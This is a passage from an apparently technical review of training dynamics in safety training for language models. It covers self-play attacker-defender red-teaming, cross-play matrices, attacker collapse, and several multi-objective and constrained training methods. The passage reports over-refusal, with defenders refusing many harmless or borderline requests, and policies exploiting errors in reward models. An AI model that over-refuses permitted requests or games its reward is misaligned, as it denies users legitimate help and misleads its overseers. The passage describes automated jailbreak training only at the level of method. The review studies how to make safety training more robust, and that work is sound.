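Even if training did reach an equilibrium, that would not determine how the model treats harmless requests. La Malfa and colleagues show that the simplified game has very different equilibria. Suppose that for some harmful prompts the best possible reward is 0, which the defender can always get by refusing. At equilibrium, the attacker sends only such prompts. A defender that refuses everything then scores 0, the best it can do, but so does one that refuses harmful prompts and answers all others helpfully. Both are at an equilibrium and satisfy the theorem.

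Any mixture of refusing everything and refusing only harmful requests is also optimal, such as a model that refuses 40 per cent of harmless requests at random. The attacker never sends harmless prompts, so the defender's behaviour on them doesn't affect its reward. In the eigenvalue test, a change in this behaviour corresponds to an eigenvalue of zero, because the game neither reverses nor amplifies it. Sampling noise, the KL penalty or later training would determine how often the finished model refuses. *Reflections and Fragments* extends the result to multi-turn conversations, where refusing everything is again optimal if the game rewards only safety.

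Self-RedTeam's actual rewards leave less freedom than the simplified game. They penalise refusals of harmless prompts, and half of the seeds are harmless, so refusing every prompt is not the defender's best strategy. But the model's compliance with harmless prompts still depended heavily on how it was trained. Before self-play, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Afterwards it complied with 53 per cent if trained without private reasoning, 85 per cent if trained with it, and 94 per cent if trained with both private reasoning and ordinary helpful answers.

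The separate adapters in *Reflections and Fragments* show a similar pattern. Across three saved versions of the defender based on Gemma 4, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 36 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The refusal rate on harmless prompts averaged 10.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Resistance to attack therefore varied much less than over-refusal, as we would expect if the game constrained resistance much more tightly. However, the saved versions may come from runs with different settings, so this is not evidence of drift within a single run.

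### What the training curves show

The published curves for Self-RedTeam show no sign of oscillation. Liu and colleagues report that the defender starts out weak, improves steadily and levels off, while the attacker's success declines. In a separate comparison, benchmark results also varied less across eight saved checkpoints from self-play with ordinary answers than across eight from defender-only training with the same answers.

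This is weak evidence against cycling. The runs lasted about 200 steps, which may be too few to show even part of a rotation, and the learning rate fell to roughly a third of its initial value by the end. The curves are averages over three runs, so oscillations out of step with one another would partly cancel. Most importantly, the curves show the current attacker playing the current defender, and that score can stay constant while the model keeps changing, as in the example with two weights.

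A cross-play matrix would be more informative. This table shows how saved versions of the attacker from throughout training perform against saved versions of the defender. As with saved debaters, it could show that the model has forgotten a defence.

Developers can also freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports this test for agents trained by self-play in simulated robotics games. The new attackers won by confusing the agents, without learning to play well in general, which showed that the agents had not reached a global equilibrium. If the attacker and defender share weights, the new attacker needs separate ones, because training it would otherwise change the defender too.

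## Attackers and defenders trained in rounds

Many methods train the attacker and the defender as two separate models and let only one of them learn at a time. Each round has two phases:

1. The developer freezes the defender and trains the attacker against it.
2. The developer freezes the new attacker and trains the defender on its attacks, usually mixed with harmless requests.

Within a phase, the model that learns descends a single loss, so it can't circle. Circling can arise only over several rounds.

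In the xy game, each phase is equivalent to one long step. Player 1's gradient doesn't change while y is fixed, so ten steps of size 0.1 move x exactly as far as one step of size 1. If the players start at (1, 0) and each phase has ten such steps, the first five rounds take them to (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), and the sixth returns them to (1, 0). With only one step of size 0.1 per phase, a cycle takes about 63 rounds. The number of rounds in a cycle therefore depends on how far the models move in each round.

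### Four patterns in a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix can show whether such a run is making progress. In the invented examples below, A1 to A4 are the attackers saved after each of four rounds, and D1 to D4 are the defenders. Each number is the percentage of attacks that succeed. The diagonal gives the matched scores, where attacker and defender come from the same round. Above the diagonal, older attackers face newer defenders, and below it, newer attackers face older defenders.

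Steady progress looks like this:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| A2 | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| A3 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| A4 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

Each new defender resists every old attacker better than the previous defender did, and each new attacker does better against every old defender. The matched score stays at 20 because both sides improve.

If the defender forgets, the matched scores can be exactly the same:

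| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| A2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A3 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| A4 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

Only the numbers above the diagonal have changed. Each defender handles the latest attacker, but older attackers become more successful again.

In the next table, the attacker has collapsed onto a few attacks:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
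| A1 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| A2 | 40 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| A3 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| A4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The fall in the matched score from 20 to 3 overstates the defender's progress, because A4 is weak even against D1, and D4 resists A1 hardly better than D2 did.

A true cycle brings both players back to where they were:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| A2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
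| A3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| A4 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The fourth row and column repeat the first row and column. Up to D3, the rows for A1 and A2 are the same as in the forgetting table, so a developer who stopped after three rounds would have little basis for distinguishing this pattern from forgetting. Even a single full return could be a coincidence.

### Old attacks against new defenders

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a cross-play matrix for language models trained over ten rounds. In each round, the attacker trained for 15 steps, then the defender trained for 15. Each defender batch combined 64 new prompts with 32 earlier successful attacks from an archive. The attacker also earned a bonus for variety, based on a grid of 120 combinations of topic and style.

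They define adversarial forgetting with the statistic

F(t₀, t) = average over x in H of [ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)],

where H is the set of attacks that succeeded at step t₀, and ASR_t(x) is the chance that attack x succeeds against the defender at step t. The defender counts as forgetting if F exceeds a chosen tolerance above zero.

This definition can miss the pattern in the forgetting table because H contains only attacks that were already working at step t₀. Suppose these attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time at t₀, 10 per cent after more training, and 80 per cent later. F is −0.8 and then −0.1, so it never becomes positive, although the defender has lost most of the resistance it had learned. Comparing each defender with the best one since t₀ would show a rise of 0.7 in the attack success rate.

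The cross-play matrix doesn't have this problem, and its results are consistent with steady progress. Matched attacks succeeded in 1.56 to 3.44 per cent of cases, and no earlier attacker succeeded against a later defender in more than 1.88 per cent. Both sides improved from round to round against any fixed opponent.

These rates are so low that forgetting would be hard to see. If the matrix uses the same 320 HarmBench requests as other tests in the paper, as the percentages suggest, 1.88 per cent is 6 successful attacks and 3.44 per cent is 11. The paper's default judge, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the training reward. On the plain HarmBench requests, it flagged 0.9 per cent of the finished 7-billion-parameter defender's answers as harmful, while GPT-4o flagged 12.19 per cent. Before training, the two judges' rates were within one percentage point of each other. Yu and colleagues acknowledge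 that the near-zero rates do not hold under an independent judge.

They also tested what the archive contributes by training a defender without it. They took 4,000 attacks archived around each of three points in a run and retried them on that run's final defender.

| Training | Attacks from step 100 | From step 200 | From step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With old attacks | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Without old attacks | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |

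Without the archive, the final defender was most vulnerable to the oldest attacks, which fits the forgetting pattern. But there was only one run of each kind, each with its own attacks, so the early attacks in the second run may simply have been stronger.

### When attacks lose their variety

Yu and colleagues also tested the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier method that alternates between two models without an archive or a bonus for variety. Its average success rate against four defenders it had not trained with fell from 43.88 per cent at step 150 to 14.33 per cent at step 300, below the untrained attacker's 33.46 per cent. Over the same period, the DACE attacker's rate rose from 63.46 to 67.71 per cent.

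The MAGIC attacker's success against its own training partner also fell, from 7.67 to 3.83 per cent. A developer who looked only at that score could have concluded that the defender had improved. But the attacker did worse against every defender, which fits collapse better than cycling, although two checkpoints are too few to tell whether it would have recovered.

Near the end of training, the MAGIC attacker used 46 per cent of the 120 combinations and the DACE attacker 88 per cent. The two were closer in entropy, a measure of variety that also reflects how evenly an attacker uses the combinations. It was 3.38 for MAGIC and 3.46 for DACE, out of a possible 4.79.

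Rotation needs two learners, so freezing the defender for a whole run can distinguish this kind of collapse from rotation. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) compared three runs of 24 attacker updates. In the first, the defender was updated after every second attacker update. In the second, the defender never changed, and the third repeated the first with the attacker's learning rate halved. The table shows how much the attacks on the same request varied, as a fraction of the untrained attacker's variety.

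| Attacker updates | Defender also trained | Defender frozen | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |

Attacks narrowed sooner against the frozen defender, but the first two runs ended close together. Rotation between the players can't explain the narrowing in the frozen run. Attacks probably narrowed because the reward depended only on success. Under the closed-form optimum from the first section, an attacker with a KL weight of 0.005 would multiply an attack's relative probability by e², or about 7, for each extra percentage point of success. This factor doesn't apply exactly because Tava used normalised rewards, but a penalty this weak does little to preserve variety.

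The difference in timing could be due to chance. Each condition had only one run, and the first two conditions already had different variety scores (0.915 and 1.074) by the first defender update, although their settings were identical until then. The attacker facing the frozen defender also alternated between two families of attack late in training, so changes of strategy over time are not enough to establish a cycle between two learners.

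Tava's records also suggest that the defender's updates had little influence on which attacks worked. An attack that resembled a recent success was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a recent failure. If the defender had been learning to block attacks that had recently worked, this advantage should have shrunk after each defender update. Instead it was 14.1 points just after an update and 12.7 points otherwise. Each update lasted only about 12 optimiser steps, and longer ones might have forced the attacker to switch to different attacks.

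### How many rounds are enough

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds. It tested the defender with five outside attack methods and scored its answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing harmful answers. The average score fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the first, second and third rounds. The attacker's success rate rose from 51 to 76 per cent, but its attacks' score on the same scale fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

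They call the shrinking gains the signature of a converging game, but three rounds are too few to distinguish convergence from the temporary levelling-off that occurs in the xy game. The outside attacks also stayed the same, so this test doesn't show whether the third defender still resisted the first attacker.

Along with these gains, the defender became overcautious about safe requests that resemble harmful ones. After the first round, it complied with only 44.4 per cent of 250 such requests, though it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests.

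Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, ran ten rounds for AI agents that read outside content in which an attacker may have planted instructions. The attacker was a search procedure that used a fixed language model and remembered which attacks had worked. Only the defender's weights changed. They also ran versions in which one side stayed fixed:

| Side that changed | Attack success at the start | At the end |
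|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Each side could clearly improve against a fixed opponent. When both trained, the defender improved faster than the attacker, though less smoothly than when it trained alone. In a later test, the defender trained on fixed attacks failed in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent for the one trained with the full method. These runs don't show whether the final defender could still resist earlier attacks, because the curves only show results against current opponents.

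The KL penalty in this method may also be less stabilising than usual. It measures distance from the defender as it was at the start of each round, so the reference moves with the model. In the xy game, suppose player 1 starts a round at x₀ and trains to the minimum of xy + (x − x₀)²/(2s). It ends at x₀ − sy, the same point it would reach with one gradient step of size s. If both players do this, they keep circling for any s below 2. A moving reference therefore limits how far the model moves in one round but, unlike a fixed one, doesn't damp the cycle.

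*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the longest sequence of rounds. They alternated between training the attacker and the defender every 10 steps, and reported that both models' rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps, or at least 25 rounds. This could be an inward spiral or ordinary adaptation and noise. The attacker also narrowed to a small set of approaches, which by itself could have made the rewards settle. In a separate comparison with 300 steps and three random seeds, switching after every step made no clear difference to safety.

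| Study | Rounds | Opponents in the main test over time |
|---|---|---|
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | 3 | Fixed outside attacks |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | Current attacker and defender |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | Saved attackers and defenders |
| Tava | 12 | Untrained defender |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | At least 25 | Current attacker and defender |

None of these studies rules out cycling in general. The DACE matrix should have revealed a large six-round cycle like the one in the xy game. But ten rounds would cover only about a sixth of a 63-round cycle, and that part could look like steady progress. The run by Bullwinkel and colleagues may have been long enough to show a slower cycle, but its reward curves aren't enough to distinguish one from other kinds of fluctuation.

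### Replaying old attacks

Replay adds old attacks to the defender's loss. This can remove the cause of a cycle if one defender can resist both old and new attacks. In the cycling table, if a defender held A1, A2 and A3 each to 20 per cent, the attacker would gain nothing by returning to an earlier strategy.

The DACE results suggest this is at least partly possible. In single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, adding replay to the rest of the method lowered the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks from 16.0 to 6.8 per cent. Compliance with safe XSTest requests rose from 90 to 94 per cent, so the defender did not become safer simply by refusing more.

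Replay works less well if resisting one attack makes the defender more vulnerable to another. Suppose player 2 in the xy game is the defender, and a third of its gradient, the share of replayed attacks in a DACE batch, comes from a running average of the attacker's past positions instead of the current one. The average lags behind the attacker, so the defender reacts late. If the average looks back about one unit of time, the continuous path changes from a circle to an outward spiral that grows by about 75 per cent per lap. Extrapolation has the opposite effect because it responds to where the opponent is going. In a real model, damping could outweigh the effect of the delay, but replay doesn't itself remove the conflict.

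Replay can also hide a cycle. A defender that trains on old attacks should do well against the attackers that produced them, which improves its scores in the cross-play matrix. Its behavior on other requests could still change from round to round, including how often it refuses harmless ones. To detect this, developers would need to test every saved defender on harmless requests and against newly trained attackers whose attacks were never in the archive.

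### Keeping earlier opponents

A developer can also keep the opponents themselves. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) save every version of both players and use the cross-play matrix to choose opponents for the next round. They calculate the mixture of attackers that does best against its worst-case defender, and the mixture of defenders that does best against its worst-case attacker. They then add a small chance of choosing any saved version, so no old opponent drops out completely.

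In the cycling table, the best attacker mixture uses A1, A2 and A3 equally often. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time against every saved defender, so the next defender can't do well by blocking only the latest attack. An equal mixture of D1, D2 and D3 limits every saved attacker to a 40 per cent success rate, but each of those defenders used alone loses 60 per cent of the time to at least one attacker.

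This is again the difference between the average and the last iterate. Man and colleagues deploy one selected version, so the mixture's protection doesn't automatically carry over to it. Their method also trains written instructions for a guardrail model instead of network weights, and it ran for only four rounds per side. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time without a guardrail and 14.1 per cent with their method. This comparison tests the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old opponents.

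### Changing the rewards

A bonus for varied attacks changes the attacker's loss and works somewhat like an entropy term, which can damp rotation as well as prevent collapse. But the bonus has to measure the right kind of variety. TriPlay-RL, a three-role method, penalises attacks whose wording is too similar. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker can avoid this penalty by rephrasing the same strategy, so they reward coverage of their grid.

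AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, updates the attacker and defender together instead of in rounds. It rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. If the attacker's reward were instead the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker would gain whenever the defender produced gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal of a harmful request.

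The paper also shows that in a simplified version with a separate set of answer probabilities for each prompt, the defender's best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. At the equilibrium, if every prompt has some chance of appearing, a small change in the attacker therefore leaves the defender's gradient at zero. This makes one of the two Jacobian blocks that link the players zero, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues come only from each player's own second derivatives. With the KL penalties included, these eigenvalues are real and positive, so training doesn't spiral near the equilibrium even though A is not zero.

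This argument would also hold if the attacker and defender had exactly opposite rewards. It depends on the defender seeing each prompt before it answers and being able to adjust each answer separately. In a neural network, the answers share weights, so the best compromise between them can depend on which prompts the attacker sends most, and this makes rotation possible again.

A shared reward removes rotation more directly, as with cooperating debaters. In WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz*, one model answers and another gives it feedback. Such a setup can be a potential game even if the feedback model is rewarded for the improvement over the first draft. The draft's score doesn't depend on the feedback model's weights, so subtracting it doesn't change that model's gradient. As long as the answering model trains on the final score, both models follow the gradient of the same function.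 But neither is rewarded for finding new ways to make the other fail, so the developer needs another source of difficult attacks.

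## Several reward models combined in one update

Developers often train a single model on several objectives by scoring each response for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, then combining the scores into one update of its parameters. The vector ξ is then a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients instead of a stack of gradients from different players. Its Jacobian still splits into a potential part S and a rotational part A.

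### Conflict without rotation

Suppose two losses, L₁ and L₂, have gradients g₁ and g₂, and the developer fixes the weights w and 1 − w before training. Then ξ = wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂ is the gradient of the single function wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂. Its Jacobian is a weighted sum of two symmetric matrices, so it is symmetric and A is zero. This holds for any number of objectives, however much they conflict. It also holds for a fixed weighted sum of frozen reward models, because the sum is itself a frozen reward.

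For example, take the losses ½[(x − 1)² + y²] and ½[(x + 1)² + y²]. The first is lowest at (1, 0) and the second at (−1, 0). Between these minima, the gradients point in opposite directions, so any step that lowers one loss raises the other. With equal weights, ξ is (x, y), and training goes straight to the origin.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. They argue that conflict does harm only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, give a two-parameter example of this in which the optimiser jumps between the walls of a steep valley in the loss and makes no progress along its floor.

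This bouncing happens because the step is too long for the curvature, though on a plot it could look like a cycle. With the loss 50y², each step multiplies y by 1 − 100η. At η = 0.0199 this factor is −0.99, so y changes sign at every step and barely shrinks. Halving η changes the factor to 0.005, and the bouncing stops. In the xy game, halving the step size only doubles the number of steps per lap. A developer can distinguish bouncing from cycling by lowering the learning rate.

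### Weights that depend on the parameters

Many methods adjust the weights during training. If w is a function of the current parameters, the product rule adds a term to the Jacobian:

J = wH₁ + (1 − w)H₂ + (g₁ − g₂)∇wᵀ,

where H₁ and H₂ are the losses' matrices of second derivatives. These are symmetric, so only the last term contributes to the rotational part:

A = ½[(g₁ − g₂)∇wᵀ − ∇w(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ].

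A is zero whenever ∇w is parallel to g₁ − g₂, the gradient of L₁ − L₂. A weight that depends only on L₁ − L₂ therefore adds no rotation. One such weight is w = exp(L₁)/(exp(L₁) + exp(L₂)), which gives more weight to the higher loss. With this weight, training descends the single function log(exp(L₁) + exp(L₂)).

In the example above, let w = ½ + y/4, which stays between 0 and 1 while y is between −2 and 2. Then ξ = (x − y/2, y), and J has the rows (1, −½) and (0, 1). The off-diagonal entries of A are −¼ and ¼, so J has a rotational part. But both eigenvalues of J are 1, so training converges to the origin without circling it. From (0, 1), x rises to about 0.18 and then falls back to zero, while y shrinks steadily.

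With three objectives, changing the weights can produce a true cycle. Suppose three points form an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and each loss is half the squared distance to one of them. The weighted update moves the parameters towards the weighted average of the three points, so a rule that sets the weights also sets this target. Suppose the rule always places the target so that the line from the parameters to the target is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the parameters, and equally long. The parameters then circle the centre forever. At a radius of 0.3, each weight stays positive, varying between about 0.05 and 0.62.

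This rule is invented, but it shows that a model can cycle with one learner and three fixed losses. Each objective gets extra weight in turn. (A weight that follows its own learning rule is a second learner, which the next section covers.)

### Rules that rule out cycling

Throughout that cycle, the parameters are inside the triangle, where no direction lowers all three losses. A rule that lowers every loss at each step can't cycle, because the losses would have to rise again for the parameters to return to an earlier point. The same is true of any rule that lowers a single fixed function at every step, as descent on one loss does.

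*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which weights the gradients of the losses with non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to make the combined gradient d as short as possible. Each loss then falls at a rate of at least ‖d‖², so if the losses have lower bounds, the updates shrink toward zero. Training stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

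There may be many such points. In the two-loss example, the shortest combination is (0, y) whenever x is between −1 and 1. From (0.5, 1), training moves straight to (0.5, 0) and stops, although the average loss is lowest at the origin. The outcome of a long run depends on where it began, but not on when the developer stops it.

Gradient surgery, or PCGrad, is the method Yu, Kumar and colleagues propose. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. The update is still a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂, with weights

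1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖² and 1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖².

Both weights exceed 1 when the gradients conflict, and a short enough step lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with two convex losses and a small enough step size, training either reaches the lowest possible total loss or ends where the gradients are exactly opposed. In the example, the gradients are exactly opposed at every point on the line between the two minima. With more than two objectives, the proof also requires the angle between the adjusted update and the ordinary one to be at most 60 degrees.

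Conflict-averse descent (CAGrad) does not require every loss to fall. Let g₀ be the gradient of the average loss. Among all updates d with ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖, CAGrad picks the one best for the worst-off objective. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary descent, and as c grows the direction approaches MGDA's. For c below 1 and a small enough step size, the average loss falls until its gradient approaches zero, so the updates cannot cycle.

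At (0.5, 0) with c = ½, CAGrad moves towards the origin at half the speed of ordinary descent. This raises the first loss but lowers the average. MGDA and PCGrad would both stay at (0.5, 0).

*Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues, 2025) limits the angle between the update and g₀ instead of the distance. The same reasoning applies, since any update at an acute angle to the gradient of a fixed loss lowers that loss if the step is short enough.

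These guarantees assume exact gradients. In practice, the optimiser computes the weights from the same noisy samples as the gradients. The weights are nonlinear functions of the gradients, so the errors don't average out, and the update is biased. In a two-parameter test with added noise, Fernando and colleagues found that PCGrad and CAGrad failed to reach a Pareto-optimal point from some starting positions. The failed runs ended at the wrong point rather than cycling. Their method computes the weights from running averages of the gradients, which removes the bias over time.

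### Conflict-averse training of language models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to language models in a method called RACO. RACO uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Each objective has its own pairs and loss, and the developer chooses the objectives' weights.

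Each RACO update has four steps:

1. Compute each objective's gradient and combine them with the developer's weights to get g₀.
2. Find the correction weights that CAGrad would use.
3. Reduce any correction weight that exceeds the developer's weight for that objective.
4. Add the resulting correction to g₀, with its length limited to c‖g₀‖.

The third step is new. When the developer's weights were 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important objective, which shifted training away from the intended balance.

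Chen, Li and colleagues prove that any point where the method settles is a stationary point of the fixed weighted loss. Their proof shows that this loss falls at every step, so exact updates can't cycle, even though the correction weights keep changing. The experiments, however, used updates computed from small samples of the data.

One experiment trained models to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both quality and brevity on Llama 3.1 8B, while the two comparison methods improved only quality.

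The results for safety were less clear. Four models with about 4 billion parameters were trained with RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared their answers with those of models trained by the other two methods. RACO's win rate ranged from 43 to 79 per cent and was above 50 per cent in 18 of 24 comparisons. The percentages suggest a test of only 83 prompts, in which case differences of a few points could be due to chance.

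### Normalising several rewards

Reinforcement learning can change the weights even if the developer hasn't chosen a rule for them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction of the update. Dividing by σ gives each prompt a weight of 1/σ, which depends on the current policy.

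Dividing by the reward's standard deviation σ adds no rotation when there is a single reward that is either 0 or 1. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the expected update is then the gradient of a single function. For large groups, that function is the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This works because σ = √(p(1 − p)) depends only on p, so the gradient of the weight 1/σ is parallel to the gradient of p. For small groups the function differs, but it still depends only on each prompt's p.

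Developers usually add several rewards together before normalising the total. The total's variance includes the covariances between the rewards, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, so a prompt's weight changes when the relationship between the rewards changes. Suppose two requirements are each worth a reward of 1, and responses to some prompt satisfy each one half the time. The total averages 1 in every case, but its standard deviation σ is 1 if responses always satisfy both or neither, about 0.71 if the two are independent, and close to 0 if nearly every response satisfies exactly one.

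The weight 1/σ is therefore no longer a function of the average reward, and its gradient can point in a different direction from the average reward's gradient. With a single prompt, this affects only the speed of training, because 1/σ multiplies the whole update. When many prompts share network parameters, the update is generally not the gradient of any single function. The prompts then have the same role as the three losses in the triangle, so a cycle is possible in principle.

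*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales all advantages in the batch together. Davis and Recht's result applies to each 0-or-1 reward separately, so before the final rescaling the expected update is the gradient of a sum of their functions, one per reward. The final rescaling is a common factor that, for large batches, mainly affects the speed of training. GDPO should therefore not cycle with 0-or-1 rewards, at least when updates are small and unclipped. Graded rewards don't have this guarantee, because their standard deviation can change while their average stays the same.

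Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and one for staying below 4,000 tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both methods reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps. Correctness fell during those steps and later recovered. This pattern can occur without a cycle, because a sum of rewards can rise while one of them falls.

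After about 400 of the 500 steps, correctness under GRPO declined again and its longest responses got longer, while GDPO kept improving. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the original model scored 29.8 per cent, GDPO 29.4 per cent and GRPO 23.1 per cent. GRPO's late decline shows that its result depended on when training stopped, but the run was too short to show whether correctness would have recovered.

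Descending a single function does not ensure a good result. If developers leave out the division by σ, the update becomes the gradient of the average total reward, so it has no rotational part. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a task where models call software tools, none of the outputs followed the required format in the final test, compared with 76 per cent for GRPO and 81 per cent for GDPO. But in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved response quality. That experiment used graded scores from a reward model, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the noise in such scores.

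Other methods change the weights deliberately. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each normalised reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range and γ controls how strongly the weight falls as s rises. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, a format reward at 90 per cent of its maximum gets one seventh of the weight of a correctness reward at 30 per cent.

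For one prompt with 0-or-1 rewards, this gives diminishing returns on each reward, and training still ascends one function (apart from the common rescaling). With many prompts, s depends on the plain average of the success rates, while the normalised gradient gives more weight to prompts with a small σ. The two gradients are no longer parallel, so a rotational part generally appears. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Wang and colleagues note that the method does not force the model to preserve objectives it has already mastered.

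Having a single function to ascend also did not predict which method worked best. Hu and colleagues replaced the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations, so that a reward with a large numerical range can't dominate the divisor. The new divisor also depends on the policy in a way that generally rules out a single function. The table gives the average share of programming problems solved on four benchmarks.

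| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

None of these papers measured rotation in the training dynamics. If there was any, it was evidently too weak to prevent good results in runs of this length.

### Retraining the reward model

So far the rewards have been fixed. But to stop the policy from exploiting a reward model's errors, developers often collect new judgements on the latest responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

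When the reward model is trained on the policy's outputs, training becomes a game between learners. The policy's loss depends on the reward model's parameters, and the reward model's loss depends on the policy. Because the two losses are different functions, the Jacobian usually has a rotational part, even though neither learner is rewarded for the other's failure.

A small example shows how this can produce a cycle. Let x be how much longer the policy's responses are than the ideal length, and let their true quality be −x²/2. The reference model has x = 1. The reward model can learn only a linear relationship between length and quality, so it learns the slope that holds for the responses it has seen. In each round, the developer restarts the policy from the reference model and applies the penalty ½(x − 1)².

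In the first round, the reward model is trained on responses at x = 1 and learns a slope of −1, which rewards shorter responses. The policy moves to x = 0, the ideal length. In the second round, the new reward model is trained only on responses at x = 0, where a small change in length makes no difference. It learns a slope of zero, so only the penalty is left and the policy returns to x = 1. The two rounds repeat forever, even though the developer restarts the policy each time.

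If the developer instead trains each reward model on the data from all rounds, the average slope in the second round is −½. The policy moves to x = ½, the best compromise between true quality and the penalty, and stays there in every later round. A reward model that could represent the whole curve would also avoid the cycle, because it would learn the same relationship from either set of responses.

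In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, which let the researchers compare the score the policy was trained on with the "gold" score it was supposed to improve.

The gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods improved little after the third. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, as it does in the small example. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, also did better. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the policy moved far from its starting point. In later rounds, they stayed positive at similar distances when the developers restarted the policy each round.

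Continuing from the previous round's policy was much less reliable. When each reward model trained on a sample of data from all rounds, these policies exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, so the failure looks more like the attacker collapse described earlier than a cycle.

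They ask whether repeated retraining solves the problem, postpones it or leads to a recurring cycle of different errors, but their experiments don't test for a cycle directly. The steady gains from restarting are evidence against a two-round alternation as large as the one in the example. But four rounds could have been too few to show a slower cycle, and the experiments could also have missed one in which the type of error changes while the average score stays the same. To look for cycles, developers could build a cross-play matrix of saved policies and saved reward models, and track features such as response length from round to round.

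## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable weight

Constrained training makes a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The weight on the harm score, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model stays below it. The multiplier has its own learning rule, so it is a second learner alongside the model.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model, which scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and moderate weights gave smaller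 gains than the adjustable weight.

### A game between a policy and a number

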